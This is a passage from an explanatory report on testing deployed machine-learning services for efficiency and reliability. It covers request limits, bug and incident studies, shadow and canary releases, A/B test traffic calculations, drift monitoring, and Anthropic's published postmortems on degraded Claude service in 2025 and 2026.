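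This is a good argument against a limit of 42 tokens, but the data support a higher limit. Ninety per cent of the Russian texts had at most 90 tokens, and the longest had 180. A limit of 180 would have truncated none of them and kept the worst case to about four times the median. Two of the tested translators used a limit of 512, which allows about twelve times the median.

Reasoning has no such natural maximum, because nobody knows in advance how long a hard question will take. If 2% of legitimate questions need more than 10,000 tokens, a limit of 10,000 cuts all of them off, and these may be the questions where users most need a reasoning model. Gu and colleagues prefer limits that adapt to the difficulty of the question, but a question that only seems difficult could then also get a high limit.

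Refusing requests also has drawbacks. Researchers tested a limit on the total number of requests that the server receiving doubtful pictures would accept from unregistered users. During an overload, the limit cut the 99th-percentile response time for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unregistered users, up from 2.8% without the limit. The devices then had to classify those pictures themselves, and accuracy for legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

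Limits on individual steps also do not guarantee a limit on the whole system. When the researchers who had limited the tracking step tried their method on a different tracker, an earlier, unprotected operation took 10.85 of the total 10.94 seconds. Gu and colleagues found no defence that researchers had shown to work across an entire system.

Testers therefore need to run the complete system with its limits switched on, and to include legitimate requests that are unusually long. Besides the amplification factor, they should report the resources a normal request uses, the deadline, the 99th-percentile response time for other users, and how many legitimate requests the limits cut short or refused.

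## What deployed systems reveal

Testers can only look for failures they think of, so records of real faults are a useful check on their plans. Researchers have studied programmers' questions on a help site, bug reports for open-source software, and companies' internal incident records. Performance problems appear to be much more common in some of these sources than in others.

### Problems that programmers ask about

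Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Performance Problems in Deep Learning Systems*, collected 224 problems with speed or resource use from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The posts dated from January 2018 to March 2021 and concerned the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and Keras. The symptoms involved time in 56.3% of the problems and memory in 25.0%. Misuse of library functions caused 51.3% of the problems, such as loading a large data set into memory all at once when the library can load it in batches.

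In 41% of cases, the problem appeared at a later stage of work than the one that introduced it. Four problems arose during software installation and surfaced only when the finished model made predictions. A common mistake is a loop that adds the same calculation to the network's computation graph on every pass. The results are correct, but each pass takes longer than the one before, so a short test may miss the slowdown.

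Cao and colleagues reproduced 58 of the problems to see whether existing tools could deal with them. TensorFlow's own profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, partly solved two. They then wrote DeepPerf, which searches source code for three known kinds of mistake without running the program. It found 488 new problems in 130 of 1,108 popular projects, with 15 false alarms. By the time the paper appeared, developers had confirmed 105 of the problems and fixed 27. In a sample of ten fixes, running time fell by an average of 35.6% for one kind of mistake and 20.4% for another.

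A tool like DeepPerf needs neither test data nor special hardware, but it finds only the mistakes on its list and does not show whether the lost time matters. When testers run the program instead, five of the ten symptoms in the study, such as a hang or steadily growing memory use, are clear signs of a fault. To judge the other five, including ordinary slowness, testers have to know how long the program should take.

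### Bug reports and incident records

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs in five programs that run language models, including vLLM. Crashes made up 65% and unexpected output 13%. Only 53 bugs (6%) involved abnormal performance, and 4% made the program hang. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 fixed bugs in software that spreads a model over many processors, and also found poor performance much less often than crashes.

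Microsoft's records of serious incidents look very different. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 incidents from April to June 2025.

| Study | What it counts | Share related to performance |
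|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | closed bug reports | 6% abnormal performance, 4% hangs |
| Chen and colleagues | serious incidents | 49.8% degraded performance |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | serious incidents | about 45% timeouts, exhausted resources or sudden delays |

The categories do not match exactly, since "degraded performance" at Microsoft includes partly failed services as well as slow ones, but the gap is much too large for that to explain it all. A bug report describes a defect, and a service can become slow without any new defect when it receives too many requests. Bug reports also over-represent faults that give a clear error message and that one person can reproduce. More than a quarter of the bugs that Liu and colleagues studied appeared while people were installing the software or converting a model, before there was a running service to slow down.

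The selection rules add to this. Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues counted only closed reports, which leaves out unsolved problems. Cao and colleagues kept only posts that contained code and had a good answer, so their sample probably includes many mistakes confined to a few lines of code and few problems with a company's infrastructure. Only about 7% of the problems they studied surfaced at the prediction stage.

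Incident records have the opposite bias. They cover severe events that somebody noticed, so a fault that makes answers slightly worse may never appear in them. The records in these two studies also come from a single company. Faults can be hard to detect automatically. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitors for the generative AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%). Monitors caught about 74% of the 2025 incidents, but the two studies selected incidents differently, so this does not show that monitoring improved.

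Tests before release evidently miss many faults. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of vLLM and another popular library in which the existing tests had missed most bugs. Operators therefore continue testing after deployment, using several methods that vary in how much they expose users to a faulty version.

### Running a new version unseen

In shadow testing, a new version runs beside the old one without users seeing its answers:

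1. The software copies each request, or a sample of them, to the new version.
2. The user receives only the old version's answer.
3. The software logs the response time, memory use and errors of both versions, and whether their answers differ.
4. Engineers look at the differences before they release anything.

This can catch a version that is slow on the picture sizes or prompt lengths that real users send, gradually fills its memory, or handles dark or blurred photographs differently from its predecessor.

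Comparing two versions of a model on the same inputs also reduces the work for specialists, who are scarce. Suppose two versions of an eye-disease model grade the same 10,000 photographs and disagree on 200. Their accuracy can differ by at most 2 percentage points, because they are right or wrong together on all the other photographs. Specialists therefore need to check only those 200 to measure the difference. If the old version was right on 110 of them, the new one on 80 and neither on the other 10, the new version is less accurate by 30 in 10,000, or 0.3 percentage points. The comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make in the same way.

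Comparing versions of a language model requires an extra step because the model's answers vary from run to run. Engineers can send some requests to the old version twice and use the rate at which its two answers disagree as a baseline.

Shadow testing uses almost twice as much computation if every request goes to both versions. An agent's shadow copy must not carry out its decisions, or a customer could receive the same refund twice. Since no user sees the new version's answers, the test cannot measure how people would respond to them.

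### Releasing to a small share of users

A canary release gives the new version to a few users first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching response times, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version if they get worse. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a design in which the software switches back automatically.

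A canary release is good at catching large, sudden failures, such as timeouts on real requests or an agent that stops working with a live booking system, but it is worse at catching slow ones. If a fault fills 1% of a server's memory every hour, the server runs out after 100 hours, long after a 48-hour monitoring period has ended. To catch the fault within that period, engineers would have to track memory use and notice that it keeps rising.

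Canary tests can also give misleading results when load is uneven. If 5% of the traffic goes to the 10% of servers running the new version, each of those servers handles about half its normal load, and delays that occur only when queues are full will not appear. Each server running the new version should get as many requests as each server running the old one.

### Randomised comparison and the traffic it needs

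Operators need a randomised comparison, or A/B test, to measure a small difference. The software randomly assigns each user to the old or the new version and keeps them on it. Both groups use the service during the same busy and quiet hours, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the version. The test can reveal a small rise in slow responses, or in how often doctors overrule a grade. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe about turning prototypes into products. The work they described included A/B tests and alerts on a model's predictions.

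Suppose that 1% of responses from the old version take longer than 2 seconds, and the operator wants to know if the new version raises this to 1.2%. Let p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.012. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 on the bell curve. With two groups of equal size, each needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 34,000 requests.

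If only 5% of users get the new version, the old version's group is 19 times as large, so its rate is known more precisely. The new version then needs about 19,000 requests, but the service has to handle about 383,000 in total to supply them.

| Requests per day | Equal groups | 5% on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 days | 38 days |
| 1,000,000 | under 2 hours | 9 hours |

The usual 48 hours is therefore far too short for a small service, though it is plenty for a large one. If a service receives 10,000 requests a day, a release to 5% of traffic collects 1,000 requests in two days. That is enough to reliably detect a rate rising from 1% to about 2.2%, but not a much smaller increase.

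These figures assume that requests are independent. In practice, a user with a slow connection has many slow responses. If each user sends m requests and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of requests grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the test takes almost twice as long. The nine hours may also be too short because they could miss the busiest part of the day.

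### Monitoring for changed inputs

A system can also get worse because its inputs change, even if nobody has modified it. To detect this, operators keep a sample of the inputs on which they tested the system. They regularly compare simple features of recent inputs, such as the brightness of photographs or the length of prompts, with those of the sample. A clinic alerted to darker photographs could discover that its new camera produces pictures outside the range of the robustness tests. An operator who sees prompts getting longer could anticipate slower responses.

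Changes in the input are not always harmful. With a million requests a day, almost any difference from the reference sample is statistically significant, so operators have to decide how large a shift matters, preferably using tests of how accuracy varies with brightness or blur.

*LatencyPrism* (2026) explains why an alarm with a fixed threshold works badly for language models, whose normal response times vary widely with the length of the request and the answer. Suppose that short requests normally take 0.5 seconds and long ones 20 seconds. An alarm set at 10 seconds goes off for every long request, while one set at 25 seconds doesn't go off even if short requests become ten times slower. A better alarm compares each response time with the time expected for a request and answer of that length.

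### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a serious failure in August and September 2025 despite using several of these methods. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the software and settings that deliver Claude's answers. They overlapped in time:

- From 5 August, some short requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August, meant to spread the load over the servers, raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.
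- On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some servers. Because of an optimisation for speed, the model occasionally produced very unlikely tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- In late August, a change to the code that selects tokens exposed a fault in a compiler. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and it sometimes returned completely wrong ones. It did so only for certain batch sizes and model settings.

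About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users had many misrouted messages, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began.

The company already ran benchmarks and spot checks and released changes to canary groups first, but these did not reveal the problem. It says its evaluations were noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still be right. It also says the symptoms differed between types of hardware, and that complaints looked like the normal variation in user feedback.

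An average can easily hide a fault like the routing error. As a rough illustration, suppose that a system scores 80% on a test when requests are correctly routed and 60% when they are misrouted (Anthropic did not publish such figures). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 points. By the same formula as for slow responses, detecting this fall would take about 775,000 graded answers before the fault and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, accuracy falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,000 answers before and 2,000 after are enough. But if engineers tested the two types of server separately, they would need only about 60 answers from each, because they would be measuring the full 20-point gap.

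Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which could catch routing errors. It also added a check for unexpected characters. The check is sensible because garbled characters were the most common sign of wrong text in the bug reports that Liu and colleagues studied, appearing in 37 of 102 cases. (The other signs were incoherent text, abnormal length, repetition, and answers that differed even with randomness switched off.) Anthropic also replaced its approximate method for selecting tokens with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

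### Savings that made Claude Code worse in 2026

The second case is more directly about efficiency. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes, each of which was meant to save time or output:

| Change | Purpose | Effect | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | shorter waits | users found the answers less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
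| Deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | faster and cheaper to resume | forgetful and repetitive behaviour | 26 March to 10 April |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in the final response | less text | worse programming | 16 April to 20 April |

Anthropic's internal tests had shown that lower reasoning effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The company judged this a good trade, but many users disagreed, which no one could have predicted from an accuracy score alone.

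The deletion of old reasoning was a programming error. The software should have deleted the reasoning once, when the user returned, but it did so again on every later turn. The error passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Each deletion also prevented the servers from reusing stored work from the previous turn, which probably defeated the purpose of deleting the reasoning. Anthropic believes this loss of reuse is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A monitor that tracked reuse in resumed sessions might have revealed the error without anyone having to judge an answer.

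The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set during the investigation. For future changes that might make the model less capable, the company plans to run broader evaluations, release the changes gradually and allow time for problems to emerge.

People outside the company had also measured the decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away. This measure is useful because it requires only a log of the agent's actions, not a judgement of the finished program. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her analysis, but it describes similar symptoms.

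Both accounts come from the company responsible, which chose what to disclose. We can't tell from two cases at one operator how common such failures are, but they show that an operator with canary releases and extensive tests can make its answers worse for weeks while trying to make a service faster or cheaper. Most monitors of speed and errors would have given little warning, because the requests still succeeded.

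### Rare failures and missing answers

Real traffic contains few examples of a rare failure. If a system fails on one photograph in a million and receives 10,000 a day, it fails about once every 100 days. If it is released to only 5% of users, the first failure would take five and a half years on average. After two days and 1,000 photographs without a failure, testers could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Deliberate searches for inputs that mislead the system or take unusually large amounts of computation are much better suited to finding rare cases.

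Low traffic causes a similar problem. Ranganathan and colleagues report that it delayed the detection of some failures. Chen and colleagues describe an alarm that goes off when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. In a service with five calls an hour, a single chance failure is 20%, enough to set off the alarm. If the operator raises the limit to avoid such false alarms, a real fault can go unnoticed for a long time.

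The lack of correct answers is harder to overcome, because substitute measures can improve while accuracy falls. In an experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini fell from 61% in the first five turns of a conversation to 8% in turns 81 to 100. Over the same period, a score for the stability of its answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers tested whether such signals could give early warning, and none passed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study in which no standard measure detected more than two of seven ways that deployed agents fail.

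Cost also cannot substitute for measuring answer quality. *ParetoBandit* (2026) simulated a language model whose answers became about 18% worse while it continued to respond and charge as usual. A program that distributed requests among several models cut this model's share from 71% to 50%, but only because it received a quality score for the answers. In a real service, that score must come from a source such as users' ratings, later outcomes or a second model, which may itself make mistakes. Metamorphic checks do not need a quality score, but they measure only stability.

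### Privacy and harm to users

Testers may not be allowed to look at the data they need. Anthropic's privacy controls restrict when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not reported, and this slowed the diagnosis in 2025. Shome and colleagues also list privacy as a constraint that makes it harder to know whether a deployed model is working correctly. Privacy limits affect efficiency tests less, because the software can record response times and token counts without storing any text. It can also record whether a metamorphic check passed without keeping the text that was checked. Such records can show that something is wrong, but engineers often need the input to find out why.

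When a system's errors can injure people, even a small release can do harm. Suppose a clinic network uses a new eye-disease model for 5% of its 10,000 daily patients for two days. Of these 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease that needs treatment. If the new model detects 85% of such cases and the old one 95%, ten more patients are wrongly told they don't have the disease. The operator would probably not find out within the two days, because these patients have no reason to complain. Switching back to the old model protects later patients, but the clinics would still have to find those ten and call them back.

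Felderer and Ramler recommend testing robustness and efficiency in production under certain conditions. The system must have a significant number of users with a clear user profile, and testers must choose their measures carefully so that the results are valid and reliable. They warn of business risks when the users are critical to the business. For safety-critical systems, developers must decide when such tests may run at all and have a clear strategy for removing defects before deployment or handling them properly afterwards. Privacy and ethical concerns may require further restrictions and monitors.

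Felderer and Ramler give no figures for how many users are enough or how much risk is acceptable, so each operator has to work these out. The traffic calculation answers part of the first question. The risk depends heavily on the test method. The clinic network could run the new model in the background, let specialists review every photograph on which the two models disagree, and release it only if it misses no more disease than the old one. A car maker can do the same with new software and record when it would have braked differently. But the recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted, so some risk remains until the new software controls a car.
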